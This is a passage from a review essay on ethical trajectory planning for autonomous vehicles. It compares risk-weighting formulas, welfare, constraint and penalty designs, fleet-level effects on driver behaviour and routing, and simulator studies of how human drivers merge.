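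Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that combines several of these aims. It defines a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do them, and takes the highest value reached at any moment of the plan. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, which estimates the chance of a serious injury. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a road user's velocity:

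$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the masses of the two road users and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is their relative speed. If a car of 1.5 tonnes and a truck of 15 tonnes collide at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the car's velocity changes by 9.1 metres per second and the truck's by only 0.9. The harm formula also includes the point of impact and treats pedestrians and cyclists separately from vehicle occupants, but it excludes age, sex and other personal characteristics.

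The planner then adds up four terms for the $n$ road users it detects:

$$J_{\text{risk}} = \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i R_i + w_E D + w_M \bigl(\max_i H_i\bigr)^{\gamma} - \frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i r_i R_i$$

$R_i$ is person $i$'s risk, $H_i$ is the harm they would suffer in a collision, and $D$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of people. The weights $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ set the importance of total risk, equality and the worst-off person, and $\gamma$ is at least 1. The last term discounts the risk of anyone responsible for the danger by a share $r_i$, which is always below 1.

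A road user can count as responsible because they broke a traffic rule, drive a heavy vehicle, or had more room to avoid the collision, like the rear driver in a rear-end crash. Geisslinger and colleagues want the discount to make someone's risk count for less without ever rewarding the planner for increasing it. That works only if the designer divides the last term by $n$, as above, but their printed formula omits this division. Without it, a person with $r_i = 0.5$ in a group of three would have a negative weight, 1/3 − 1/2, and the planner would be rewarded for raising their risk.

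The total-risk term averages over the $n$ detected road users, so each one's risk counts for less as $n$ grows. The separate costs that Geisslinger and colleagues add for the vehicle's progress and comfort do not shrink. A pedestrian's risk therefore counts one-tenth as much against the vehicle's progress when the planner detects twenty road users as when it detects two, even if the additional eighteen are in no danger. A plain sum would avoid this and let the designer base the trade-off between time and risk on an official value of life, whereas the published planner leaves it to the choice of weights.

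The equality term can make the planner raise one person's risk without helping anyone else. Suppose the passenger faces a risk of 3 under two plans, while the cyclist faces 1 under the first and 3 under the second. The average risk is 2 in the first plan and 3 in the second, but the difference in risk is 2 in the first and 0 in the second. With equal weights, the first plan scores 4 and the second scores 3, so the planner picks the second, which is worse for the cyclist and no better for the passenger. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. With two people, the problem arises whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$.

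The term for the worst-off person ignores how likely a collision is. In the example of the truck and the cyclist, it gives all three positions the same penalty as long as each leaves some chance of hitting the cyclist at the same speed. Slowing down lowers the penalty, because a slower collision does less harm. But used alone, the term would also penalise a one-in-a-billion chance of a severe injury more than a 10% chance of a moderate one. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in some situations.

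Before applying any of these terms, the planner discards plans that exceed a maximum acceptable risk. If no plans remain, it chooses among the discarded ones by risk alone, ignoring progress and comfort. *Autonomous driving* (2023), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of a vehicle waiting to overtake a cyclist while a truck approaches in the opposite lane. The vehicle stays behind the cyclist until the risk to everyone is acceptable. Geisslinger and colleagues think society should decide the maximum risk and how to weight the terms, and they do not say what either should be.

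### Who bore the risk in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared an equal-weight version of their planner with a selfish version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and did not react.

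Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison covers the 100 highest for each group of road users. The selfish and ethical planners, which both considered risk, reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner left the vehicle with about as much risk as the selfish one did, but put much less on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than the vehicle, because a collision harms them more.

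The harm in the collisions that occurred broadly followed this pattern, except that pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this exception to errors in the risk model and the small number of collisions. The planner was minimising its own estimate of risk, so a fall in that estimate is weaker evidence than a fall in injuries would be. At the time, they had tested the planner only in simulation, and TUM announced plans for road tests with a research vehicle.

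Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used the terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off person to train a policy by reinforcement learning. They gave the policy an ordinary reward for driving well and a limit on its accumulated risk cost. During training, the weight on this cost rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below, so the method combines features of a penalty and a constraint. Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 Waymo-recorded scenarios and tested it on 75 others. The table shows average risk on the 0-to-1 scale and includes a policy trained with no risk cost for comparison.

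| Training | Risk to the vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish, loose limit | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical, loose limit | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Selfish, strict limit | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical, strict limit | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Even the selfish policies put far less risk on others than the policy with no risk cost, partly because a vehicle that avoids being hit usually avoids hitting someone as well. The interests of passengers and others diverge mainly when the vehicle has to choose whom to approach, as it does between the truck and the cyclist.

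Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also makes the vehicle itself safer. Their results support this under the strict limit but not under the loose one, where the selfish policy put the vehicle at less risk. The results also varied widely between scenarios. Under the strict limit, the ethical policy's risk to others averaged 0.071 with a standard deviation of 0.074. The training method mattered at least as much as the objective. When Li and Okhrin removed the part of the network that remembers earlier moments, the ethical policy under the strict limit posed more risk to others than the selfish one (0.213 against 0.158).

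Tolksdorf and colleagues note that the same encounter can carry a different risk for each road user. Someone in a small car is at greater risk from a truck than the truck's driver is from the car, and a driver being overtaken may not see the vehicle in their blind spot. They say that Geisslinger's planner accounts for neither difference, although its harm formula does assign more harm to the lighter vehicle. Their own planner estimates how well each driver can predict the autonomous vehicle, and uses this to calculate the risk from that driver's point of view.

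The tests covered 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merges and on a recorded stretch of highway. An egoistic planner minimised the risk to the vehicle, an altruistic one minimised the risk to everyone else, and a collective one minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The overall risk was the same or lower. The altruistic planner had the worst overall result, since it put much more risk on the vehicle without consistently protecting others any better. In Bansal's study, fully altruistic lane changes, which also ignored the passenger, likewise failed to produce the best overall result.

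Passengers might accept a small increase of this kind. Participants in an experiment by Krügel were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users.

In one of the merges, the collective planner sped up and took a narrow gap when it assumed that other drivers could predict it well, but slowed and took a larger gap further back when it assumed that they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these assumptions by hand. A welfare planner would also treat a surprised driver differently. It would use its own best estimate of the chance of injury instead of averaging two estimates of the same collision, then add the driver's fright as a loss and allow for a late reaction in the driver model. The simulations couldn't test the effects of fright or late reactions because the other drivers had no feelings and did not react to the vehicle.

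### Helmets, safer cars and fairness

Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, also uses the case of the two motorcyclists to argue that minimising total harm can be unfair to individuals. A vehicle that hits the rider with the helmet to minimise harm would also hit the car with the better safety rating. One group, such as riders without helmets, may repeatedly benefit at another's expense.

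The fairness terms that Geisslinger and colleagues add do not solve this problem. Suppose a collision would kill the rider with a helmet in 40% of cases and the rider without one in 60%. Hitting the helmeted rider gives the lower total risk, the smaller difference in risk between the riders (since the one the vehicle avoids is at no risk), and the smaller harm to the worst-off person. All three terms favour hitting the helmeted rider because each is calculated for one manoeuvre at a time, whereas Goodall objects to a pattern over many.

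The vehicle would hit the rider without a helmet if the designer discounted that rider's risk by more than a third because they chose not to wear one. But more riders would die, and going without a helmet endangers nobody else. The designer could instead leave helmets out of the harm estimate, as Geisslinger and colleagues do. If the vehicle then hits each rider equally often, the average chance of a death is 50%, compared with 40% if it always hits the rider with the helmet. A utilitarian could still prefer to ignore helmets if more people wore them as a result.

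The unfairness is also limited. A vehicle will rarely have to choose which of two riders to hit, while a helmet protects its wearer in every ordinary crash, so the rider with the helmet would still be much safer overall. The same is true of someone in a car with a high safety rating.

Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, gives a more general reply. People usually don't know in advance which position they will be in when a conflict arises, so a policy of minimising total harm tends to give everyone a similar risk. Berkey wants manufacturers to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible, but gives priority to reducing deaths and injuries when the two aims conflict, which avoids levelling down.

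Both aims often count against a selfish planner. In one of Berkey's cases, a bus carrying 31 people has swerved into the path of an autonomous car on a cliffside road. If the car continues, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90% chance of going over the cliff and killing everyone on the bus, or about 28 expected deaths. If the car steers into the cliff wall, its one occupant has a 10% chance of dying. A car that always protected its occupant would continue. Berkey adds that the first owners of such cars will probably be richer than average, so selfish cars would shift risk from richer people to poorer ones.

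The argument from not knowing one's position is weaker when people can tell in advance that they will bear more of the risk. Berkey mentions someone who regularly drives a road in the direction in which minimising total harm tends to endanger them. People who always wear helmets or cycle everywhere are in a similar position. When cyclists or pedestrians are involved, Berkey thinks the vehicle's occupants should bear more than an equal share of the risk, because the occupants create most of the danger. A welfare sum already gives cyclists some protection because they are more likely to be hurt, but it gives them no extra weight for being less dangerous to others.

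*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes that each road user has a claim on the vehicle, which is stronger the more seriously they could be hurt. In an unavoidable collision, the vehicle acts on the strongest claim instead of adding up risks. The designer may strengthen some claims, such as the passenger's. Suppose swerving would badly injure one person and braking would injure five others slightly less badly. The one person has the strongest claim, so the vehicle brakes and injures the five. This result follows from the philosophers' objection to adding up complaints, but a utilitarian will see it as a good reason to add them up.

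Goodall expects automated vehicles to need a combination of theories, and points to radiation protection, which aims to keep total exposure low but also limits each person's dose. A planner designed this way would minimise total risk among the plans that keep each person's risk within a fixed limit. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would come close to this if its terms for equality, the worst-off and responsibility were removed. A limit for each person also avoids levelling down, because it gives the planner a reason to raise one person's risk only when that brings someone else's under the limit. In the example of the truck and the cyclist, a limit of 4.5 would move the car from beside the truck to the middle of the lane. The passenger's risk would fall from 5 to 4 and the cyclist's would rise from 1 to 4, adding 2 to the total.

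### Comparing the three designs

A penalty that covers everyone, with a weight of 1 and the fully helpful baseline, ranks plans exactly as the welfare sum does. Penalty-based designs differ from the welfare sum when they leave people out, use another weight or ignore gains. The carrying-on baseline suits a designer who thinks the vehicle should avoid making others worse off but owes them no help. A utilitarian gives no weight to that distinction, and acting on it loses 3 person-seconds each time the gap case occurs.

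A weight above 1 can serve as a safety margin against an overconfident forecast. In the ramp case, a weight of about 1.74 raises the threshold to 0.95, the same as the 5% limit on making H brake hard. Unlike that limit, it also makes the vehicle slow in the gap case, as long as the baseline is absent or fully helpful. Like the limit, however, it makes the vehicle wait when $p$ is 0.9, even though merging would be better for everyone combined. A weight below 1 lowers the threshold. At 0.5, the vehicle moves in when $p$ is 0.7, and the three people lose an average of 1.5 person-seconds even though the forecast is correct.

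The penalty also needs an estimate of the baseline, which can be wrong. If the planner sets the ramp driver's baseline too low, every plan looks worse by the same amount and the decision stays the same. If it sets the baseline more than 3 person-seconds too high in the gap case, most of the driver's wait no longer counts as an inconvenience, and the vehicle stops letting the driver in. Nobody can directly check a baseline that assumes the vehicle is absent, because the vehicle is always there when it records what happens.

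Constraints are the easiest design to audit. An inspector can use a driving record to measure the gap the vehicle left and compare it with the rule. For the other two designs, the inspector also needs the forecasts the planner was using at the time, and has to work out whether the expected gain justified the harm. In a welfare sum, equal weights are the standard and any departure needs a reason, but there is no such standard for $\lambda$. Sun and colleagues say that $\lambda$ is hard to set, and that learning it from human drivers might describe how people drive without showing how a car should.

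| | Welfare sum | Constraints | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp case | Moves in if $p$ is above 0.80 | Moves in if $p$ is at least 0.95, with the 5% limit | Moves in if $p$ is above 0.80 at a weight of 1; the threshold rises with the weight |
| Gap case | Slows | Keeps its speed, unless a rule requires courtesy | Slows with the absent or fully helpful baseline if the weight is above 0.4; keeps its speed with the carrying-on baseline |
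| Agent model needed | How likely each response is, and what everyone gains or loses | Limits on what others might do, or the probability of a bad event | The same as the welfare sum for everyone the penalty covers, plus a baseline |
| If the model is wrong | Acts on the error whenever it changes the sign of the expected total | Tolerates moderate errors, but not confident ones | Acts on the error, with more margin at higher weights; a baseline set too high hides harm |
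| Ease of audit | Moderate: equal weights are a clear standard, but checking a decision requires the forecasts | High: an inspector can often check each rule against the driving record | Low: an inspector needs the weights, the baseline and the forecasts |

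## Counting effects beyond the single manoeuvre

The welfare sum, the constraints and the penalty all apply to one manoeuvre at a time, over the next few seconds. But a company may run thousands of vehicles on the same planner. Drivers can learn from each merge what to expect from the next vehicle, and each merge can slow people far outside sensor range. A planner that always chooses the best manoeuvre for each merge may therefore do less good over a year than one that sometimes chooses otherwise.

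### Drivers who learn to refuse

In the ramp case, a self-interested H yields once the vehicle has moved in and loses 2 person-seconds, but would lose nothing if the vehicle waited. H can make vehicles wait by building a reputation for refusing to yield, if the fleet recognises individual cars and keeps a separate estimate of $p$ for each. H loses one person-second more by refusing than by yielding. Once the estimate for H's car falls below 0.8, the vehicles wait, and H saves 2 person-seconds in every later encounter. Each time they wait, the three people together miss a gain of 3 person-seconds.

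A fleet that doesn't recognise individual cars gives people less reason to refuse to yield, since one refusal hardly changes an average over thousands of drivers. But if the planner judges H's willingness from H's movements, even an anonymous driver can easily look unwilling. Suppose the yielding drivers in the earlier probing example learn that the vehicle merges when they slow, so they stop slowing. A driver who doesn't slow then yields with probability 0.72, so the vehicle waits. The average gain of 1.3 person-seconds from probing disappears, although drivers are as willing to yield as before.

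People can also take advantage of a welfare planner by increasing what they would lose if the vehicle didn't yield. Suppose the ramp driver in the gap case could merge behind F and lose only 2 seconds, but drives past that gap to the end of the ramp, where waiting would take 6. The vehicle should now slow, because its passenger and F would lose only 3 seconds between them. The ramp driver then loses nothing, but the total loss is 3 person-seconds instead of 2. Slowing is the best act at that moment, but it rewards a habit that adds 1 person-second to the total delay each time.

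A firmer fleet could refuse to slow for drivers who had passed up a usable gap. Let $m$ be the share of these drivers who missed the gap by mistake and would miss it under any policy. They lose 6 each, while the others learn to take the gap and lose 2 each. The average loss is $6m + 2(1-m)$, which is below 3 only if $m$ is less than a quarter. This limit is lower if a driver who runs out of ramp might crash.

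### Choosing acts or choosing policies

Philosophers distinguish act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own results, from rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by the results of people generally following them. A human driver can face a conflict between the two. For a vehicle maker it mostly disappears, because the maker's act is to release software that will then decide every merge. The maker should compare whole policies:

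$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_n \mathbb{E}\bigl[W_n(\pi, p_n)\bigr], \qquad p_{n+1} = f(p_n, \pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $W_n$ is the total welfare in encounter $n$, $p_n$ is the probability that drivers yield in that encounter, and $f$ describes how they learn. A planner that maximises each $W_n$ separately treats $p_n$ as fixed. This is the same mistake that a planner with a fixed forecast makes, but over months instead of seconds.

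Suppose $p$ is 0.75. If each merge is judged separately, the vehicle should always wait, and the total stays at 0. If the fleet moved in anyway, it would lose 0.75 person-seconds per merge. Suppose that after 1,000 merges drivers have learned to expect this and $p$ rises to 0.9. Each merge now gains 1.5 person-seconds, and the fleet recovers its losses within another 500 merges. But if the designer includes a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal crash per merge, the later gain of 1.5 becomes a loss of about 0.8. And if drivers don't learn as expected, the early losses continue.

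### How people treat cautious machines

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse who gives way when a pedestrian meets an autonomous vehicle. It models the encounter as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians today usually give way even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted. An autonomous vehicle is neither, so people can step out confident that it will stop if it has room to brake. They do need to know which cars are driverless, according to The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*, which draws on the same analysis. Millard-Ball also expects autonomous vehicles to exploit one another by cutting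 in front of cars that are sure to yield.

A utilitarian also counts the pedestrian's gain. At the official American rates, ten seconds less waiting at the kerb is worth about 20 seconds of car travel. If stopping delays each car by 8 seconds, the crossing raises total welfare when it stops two cars with one occupant each, and lowers it when it stops three. But the pedestrian decides whether to cross, and the vehicle has to brake for someone in the road however many cars are behind it. Millard-Ball's remedies are therefore for city planners, who can use fences and enforcement or design streets around people on foot.

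*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes an online game that tested exploitation. Each of 55 participants drove across a one-lane bridge 20 times while an automated car came the other way. They lost a cent of pay every two seconds, and the car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way. For 18 participants, the automated car always backed off when the human drove onto the bridge. For the other 37, it also backed off, but in the next round it honked and held the bridge for about 18 seconds.

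About 15% of each group never forced the car back. Of the rest, all 16 who faced the car that always yielded forced it back again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced retaliation. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time. The experiment didn't test the honking separately, so it may have contributed. Participants also met the same car in every round, whereas a highway driver meets different vehicles and would have to connect them with one fleet.

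Retaliation is never the best individual act, because it delays both cars. Going first saved the human about 4 seconds, while each punishment delayed the two cars by more than 30 person-seconds in total. On a highway it would also delay everyone behind. Retaliation can do more good than harm only as a policy, and only if it prevents a lot of bullying. Planning over policies doesn't make a selfish car considerate. Cooper and colleagues calculated that a selfish car that could commit in advance would do best by taking the bridge first every time, whoever had priority.

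Experiments without cars show a similar readiness to exploit machines. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments, which found that people became more selfish with computerised players and tried to take advantage of them. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 people play a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. People cooperated less with AI agents that always cooperated than with other people. They cooperated about as often as with other people when playing with "fair" agents, which balanced both sides' interests, slightly favoured their own, and sometimes broke promises. This result counts against assuming that people will return unconditional cooperation. It doesn't show that a vehicle should be unreliable, because the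 fair agents differed from the others in more than their broken promises. The same paper cites earlier research in which drivers denied autonomous vehicles the right of way at junctions more often than they did human drivers.

The tendency isn't universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. The Japanese participants treated both alike. A fleet may therefore need to be firmer in one country than in another, even with the same objective. Participants in all these games risked only small sums of money, not a crash.

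### Delay beyond the planner's horizon

A merge also affects people who learn nothing from it. Suppose the through lane is full, with a car every two seconds. Wherever the vehicle enters, everyone behind it has to drop back until a spare gap absorbs the extra car. H and F are delayed if it enters ahead of H, but not if it enters behind F. The cars further back lose the same time either way, so a planner comparing the two plans can leave them out. For the same reason, the four extra cars in the earlier gap case count against slowing only if the ramp driver would otherwise have entered behind them.

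This stops being true when a merge wastes road space. If H brakes harder than necessary, an empty stretch opens in front of H. Suppose it reaches a bottleneck with a queue behind it, so that the bottleneck stands idle for $\varepsilon$ seconds. Every one of the $N$ cars that pass before the queue clears then arrives $\varepsilon$ seconds later:

$$\text{extra delay} = N\varepsilon$$

With 200 single-occupant cars, half a second of idle road adds 100 person-seconds of delay. Even 0.015 seconds cancels the 3 person-seconds gained from a successful merge. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites research showing that badly executed lane changes can set off stop-and-go waves. It also cites throughput losses of 3 to 20% once congestion begins at weaving ramps, where an on-ramp and an off-ramp are close together.

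A planner that looks six seconds ahead predicts H's braking but none of these later effects. Extending its horizon to ten minutes wouldn't help, because nobody can forecast individual drivers that far ahead. A designer could instead add a penalty at the end of the short plan, equal to the road time the merge wastes multiplied by the expected length of the queue. Traffic data could supply the expected queue length.

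### Reordering traffic to fit more cars on the road

*Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) proposes that automated cars deliberately reorganise traffic to fit more cars on the road. Automated cars can follow one another closely but need a normal gap behind a human driver, so they take up less road when they travel together. They first move into suitable lanes. Where a lane should be fully automated, they then slow down in front of human drivers so that the humans move out. Finally, they close up into groups, again influencing any drivers in the way. Each car computes its influence on one driver with the nested best-response method described earlier.

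Let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of automated cars in a lane, $L$ for the length of a car, $h$ for the normal gap and $\bar h$ for the short one. The average road space per car is

$$L + \alpha^2 \bar h + (1-\alpha^2)h \;\;\text{(random order)}, \qquad L + \alpha \bar h + (1-\alpha)h \;\;\text{(grouped)}$$

The square appears because a short gap needs two automated cars in a row. Lazar and colleagues use 4 metres for $L$, 30 for $h$ and 11 for $\bar h$, which limits the gain from perfect ordering to about 20%. In a common traffic formula, 20% more capacity cuts congestion delay by about half.

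Much of this gain does not require influencing anyone. The formulas give the following capacities for a two-lane road where half the cars are automated.

| Arrangement | Cars per kilometre of lane |
|---|---|
| Random order in both lanes | 34 |
| Automated cars choose the best lanes | 38 |
| Automated cars also form one group | 41 |

The automated cars can achieve an 11% improvement by changing lanes themselves. Moving human drivers out of the way adds at most another 7%. Lazar and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated cars, with simulated human drivers. They maximised capacity, so the time and patience of a driver stuck behind a deliberately slow car did not count against the plan.

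### When altruistic vehicles reduce total delay

Vehicles designed to reduce total delay may fail to do so if other drivers fill the space they leave. Wang, He and Li study through traffic in the outer lane of a weaving ramp. Each driver can stay in that lane, among cars joining and leaving, or move to the inner lane. Selfish drivers move over too often because they ignore the delay they cause there. In one example, about 60% stay, but total delay would be lowest if about 70% did.

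Suppose 40% of these vehicles are altruistic and all of them stay. The outer lane gets busier, so more selfish drivers leave it, until 60% of the traffic is again staying and total delay is the same as before. Total delay falls only once more than 60% of the vehicles are altruistic, because all the selfish drivers have then left the lane. It reaches its minimum at a share of about 70%. In between, the altruistic vehicles themselves are delayed more. In a second example, Wang, He and Li gave drivers and vehicles a mixture of social value orientations, and the improvement began at about 75% instead of 65%. They calibrated the model on simulated free-flowing traffic, so the percentages would differ on a congested ramp.

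Altruism can also make delay worse. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, study the choice of route across a road network. If the travel time on a road is $t(f)$ when its traffic is $f$, a selfish driver counts $t(f)$. An altruistic vehicle counts

$$t(f) + f\,t'(f)$$

where the second term is the delay that one more car causes everyone else on that road. The effect on total travel time depends on the network.

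- Total travel time falls, or at least doesn't rise, if no route carries more human drivers than before. This always holds where every route passes through the same points in the same order and drivers choose only between parallel roads.
- It stays the same if all routes take equally long when empty, because selfish and altruistic vehicles then rank the routes identically.
- It rises if the altruistic vehicles choose a route that selfish drivers avoid, and lose more time there than everyone else gains after adjusting. Yi and Wei prove this for small shares of altruistic vehicles and travel times that rise in a straight line with traffic.

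Their harmful example has two ordinary routes, one through junction A and one through junction B, plus a connecting road from A to B and a slow direct road. Their travel times give the following result for 1,000 cars, with minutes as an illustrative unit.

| | All selfish | 4% altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Cars through A only | 32 | 15 |
| Cars through B only | 527 | 496 |
| Cars through A, then B | 441 | 449 |
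| Cars on the direct road | 0 | 40 |
| Minutes on each of the first three routes | 13.89 | 13.72 |
| Minutes on the direct road | 18.30 | 18.34 |
| Total minutes | 13,892 | 13,902 |

The 40 altruistic cars lose about 178 minutes between them and the other 960 gain only 168, so total travel time rises by less than 0.1%. When all the other cars are selfish, one altruistic car could cut the total by about half a minute by moving from the route through A to the direct road, as long as nobody else changed route. But some drivers respond to the lighter traffic by taking the connecting road, which adds traffic to both halves of the network and cancels the saving. In another version of the network, altruistic vehicles reduce the total.

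The altruistic cars cause harm because they treat other drivers' routes as fixed. Yi and Wei prove that, under ordinary conditions, a central controller that makes the same assumption reaches the same outcome. A fleet choosing routes needs an accurate agent model as much as a single car choosing a gap does. If the fleet correctly predicted how drivers would respond, it could avoid the harm, since it could always fall back on the selfish routes. The vehicles at the weaving ramp do predict this, which is why they never increase the total there.

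Counting others' delay can also make learning easier. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, simulated 22 commuters choosing between a short road with a yield sign and a slightly longer one with priority. The short road was best both for each traveller and for everyone together. Ten commuters then switched to automated cars, which had to learn by trial and error which road to take. Some cars received a reward based only on their own travel time. Others also received a reward based on their effect on the other travellers, which the researchers measured by rerunning the simulation without each car.

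The second kind of car came close to the best outcome within about 100 simulated days. After training, these cars averaged 57 to 60 seconds per trip, against 62 to 66 for the selfish cars, and human drivers saved even more time. Selfish cars also had no reason to prefer the worse road, but they took longer to learn this. In a model of a real French town, where the selfish and social optimum differ, total travel time fell by only 5 seconds out of about 27,494, well within the variation between runs. The human drivers never changed routes, so the study couldn't detect the kind of adjustment that caused the harm in Yi and Wei's network.

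### Steering drivers for the general good

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a car optimising its reward in this way can "implicitly manipulate" what the human driver does. The welfare case for allowing this is that the time saved can exceed the time lost. If slowing in front of one driver delays that driver by 4 seconds and saves 100 other people a tenth of a second each, the net saving is 6 person-seconds. Drivers also influence one another all the time, and a vehicle that ignored its influence would still have it. The driver who loses 4 seconds one day is among the 100 who gain on other days.

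The objection is that the driver behind has no say, whereas the vehicle's passenger chose to travel in it. A driver who changes lanes to get round a slow car believes that it just happens to be slow. They also can't tell a car that is raising road capacity from one that is clearing the lane for its owner's paying customers. An indicator also influences drivers, but it gives them accurate information and leaves them to decide. The autonomy condition discussed with constraint-based designs offers little protection, since changing lanes rarely defeats anybody's plans.

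A workable test is whether the driver would accept the influence if told what the vehicle did, why, and how it affected them. The driver should be asked about the practice in general, because someone who has just lost 4 seconds has an obvious reason to say no. Edging over with the indicator on would probably pass, and it still works when everyone knows what it means. Entering so close that H is afraid to refuse would probably fail, as would braking in front of a driver to test their attention when the vehicle has no use for the information.

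People may accept even unwelcome influence if they understand it. In the bridge game, 85% of participants in the group that faced retaliation called the automated car's behaviour fair, compared with 91% in the group whose car always yielded, and the difference was not statistically significant. Designers could show drivers recordings of planned manoeuvres with an explanation, and drop those that most of them reject. The drivers' answers would also improve the welfare estimate, because planners leave out the harm of resentment and because influence that depends on secrecy will weaken as drivers learn what the fleet is doing.

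The test and the welfare sum can still disagree when people would reject an influence that leaves them better off on average. A utilitarian would then use the influence if the gain were large and certain enough to outweigh the resentment. The road capacity figures are not strong evidence for using it, since automated cars can achieve most of the gain openly by choosing their own lanes.

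## Testing the driver model and measuring the welfare gained

After choosing an objective and a driver model, a designer still has to find out whether the vehicle makes people better off. The planner's estimate can't show this, because it comes from the same driver model used to choose the plan. The designer should therefore test the driver model first, using people who can react to each other.

### Two drivers and one merge point

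Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, ran a test of this kind at Delft University of Technology. Nine pairs of participants watched a top-down view, on a screen, of two roads that joined at a single point. Each person controlled one car with a gas pedal and a brake pedal but could not steer, and neither driver had right of way. The cars began in a tunnel at fixed speeds of about 10 metres per second, so that both drivers could see how fast they were going. The drivers then had about five seconds to settle who would go first. They were told to keep to their initial speed but avoid a collision. If they collided, both had to wait 20 seconds. A curtain and headphones prevented them from communicating except through the movement of their cars.

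In all 11 starting conditions, the cars would have collided if neither driver had changed speed. Each pair drove each condition ten times, and 28 of the 990 trials ended in a collision. The human data on projected lead and relative speed described earlier came from these trials.

Ten of the conditions gave one driver an advantage. In five of them, the same car went first in every collision-free trial, whichever pair was driving, and in a sixth there was one exception. The outcome therefore depended mostly on the cars' positions and speeds. Siebinga and colleagues warn against calling drivers rude or courteous based only on who went first. A planner that infers a driver's SVO angle from their movements could make that mistake by treating a driver who only had a head start as competitive. The lack of right of way may have exaggerated the effect of position and speed, but it is unlikely to have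 created it.

The speed records are also evidence against modelling drivers as continuously making a best response. People pressed a pedal to one level, held it there, then abruptly changed to another. They seem to have looked for a plan that was good enough and kept to it until it stopped working. Adding small random errors to a best response would not produce these long stretches of constant acceleration. This objection applies less to the model of mistakes used in the ramp case, because H makes a single choice between yielding and refusing.

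In most trials both drivers acted at once, one speeding up while the other slowed down. Sadigh's nested planner can't represent this, because it treats the human as responding to a plan that the vehicle has already fixed.

### Drivers who act when the risk gets too high

*A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) proposes a different account of the same trials. Each simulated driver has a plan for their own speed and a belief about where the other car will be. The belief becomes less certain if the other car moves erratically. The driver estimates the probability of a collision from the plan and the belief, and keeps to the plan unless that probability rises above a personal threshold. The driver then makes a new plan that brings it back below the threshold, and returns to normal driving once the risk has stayed low for a while.

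The model had 29 collisions in 990 simulated trials, against 28 for the human drivers, and left an average gap only 0.3 metres larger. It reproduced the abrupt changes of speed and the pairs in which one person did nearly all the work of avoiding a collision. In the model, this imbalance arises because a driver who tolerates more risk leaves the other to act. A model with only one responsive driver can't explain how a pair shares that work.

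Siebinga and colleagues fitted the thresholds to the same drivers they compared the model with, and set ten other parameters by hand, which weakens the close match as evidence for the model. Speed differences also affected the model's behaviour less than they affected people's, and a simulated driver occasionally stopped completely, which no human did. A stronger test would be to check whether the model predicts the behaviour of new pairs of drivers.

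If drivers do act on thresholds, a welfare planner with a best-response model will misjudge who loses. In the earlier example, the vehicle takes $g$ metres from the gap H likes to keep, H drops back $h$ metres, and H loses $(g-h)^2 + h^2$ person-seconds. A best-response H drops back $g/2$ metres. Suppose instead that H does nothing until the gap is 1.5 metres too short, and that the vehicle takes 1.4 metres.

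| | H's loss | F's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the best-response model | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.68 |
| Actual, if H has a threshold | 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |

The total is only slightly wrong, but H loses twice as much as predicted. If the vehicle takes another 20 centimetres, H brakes suddenly, which the gradient does not show.

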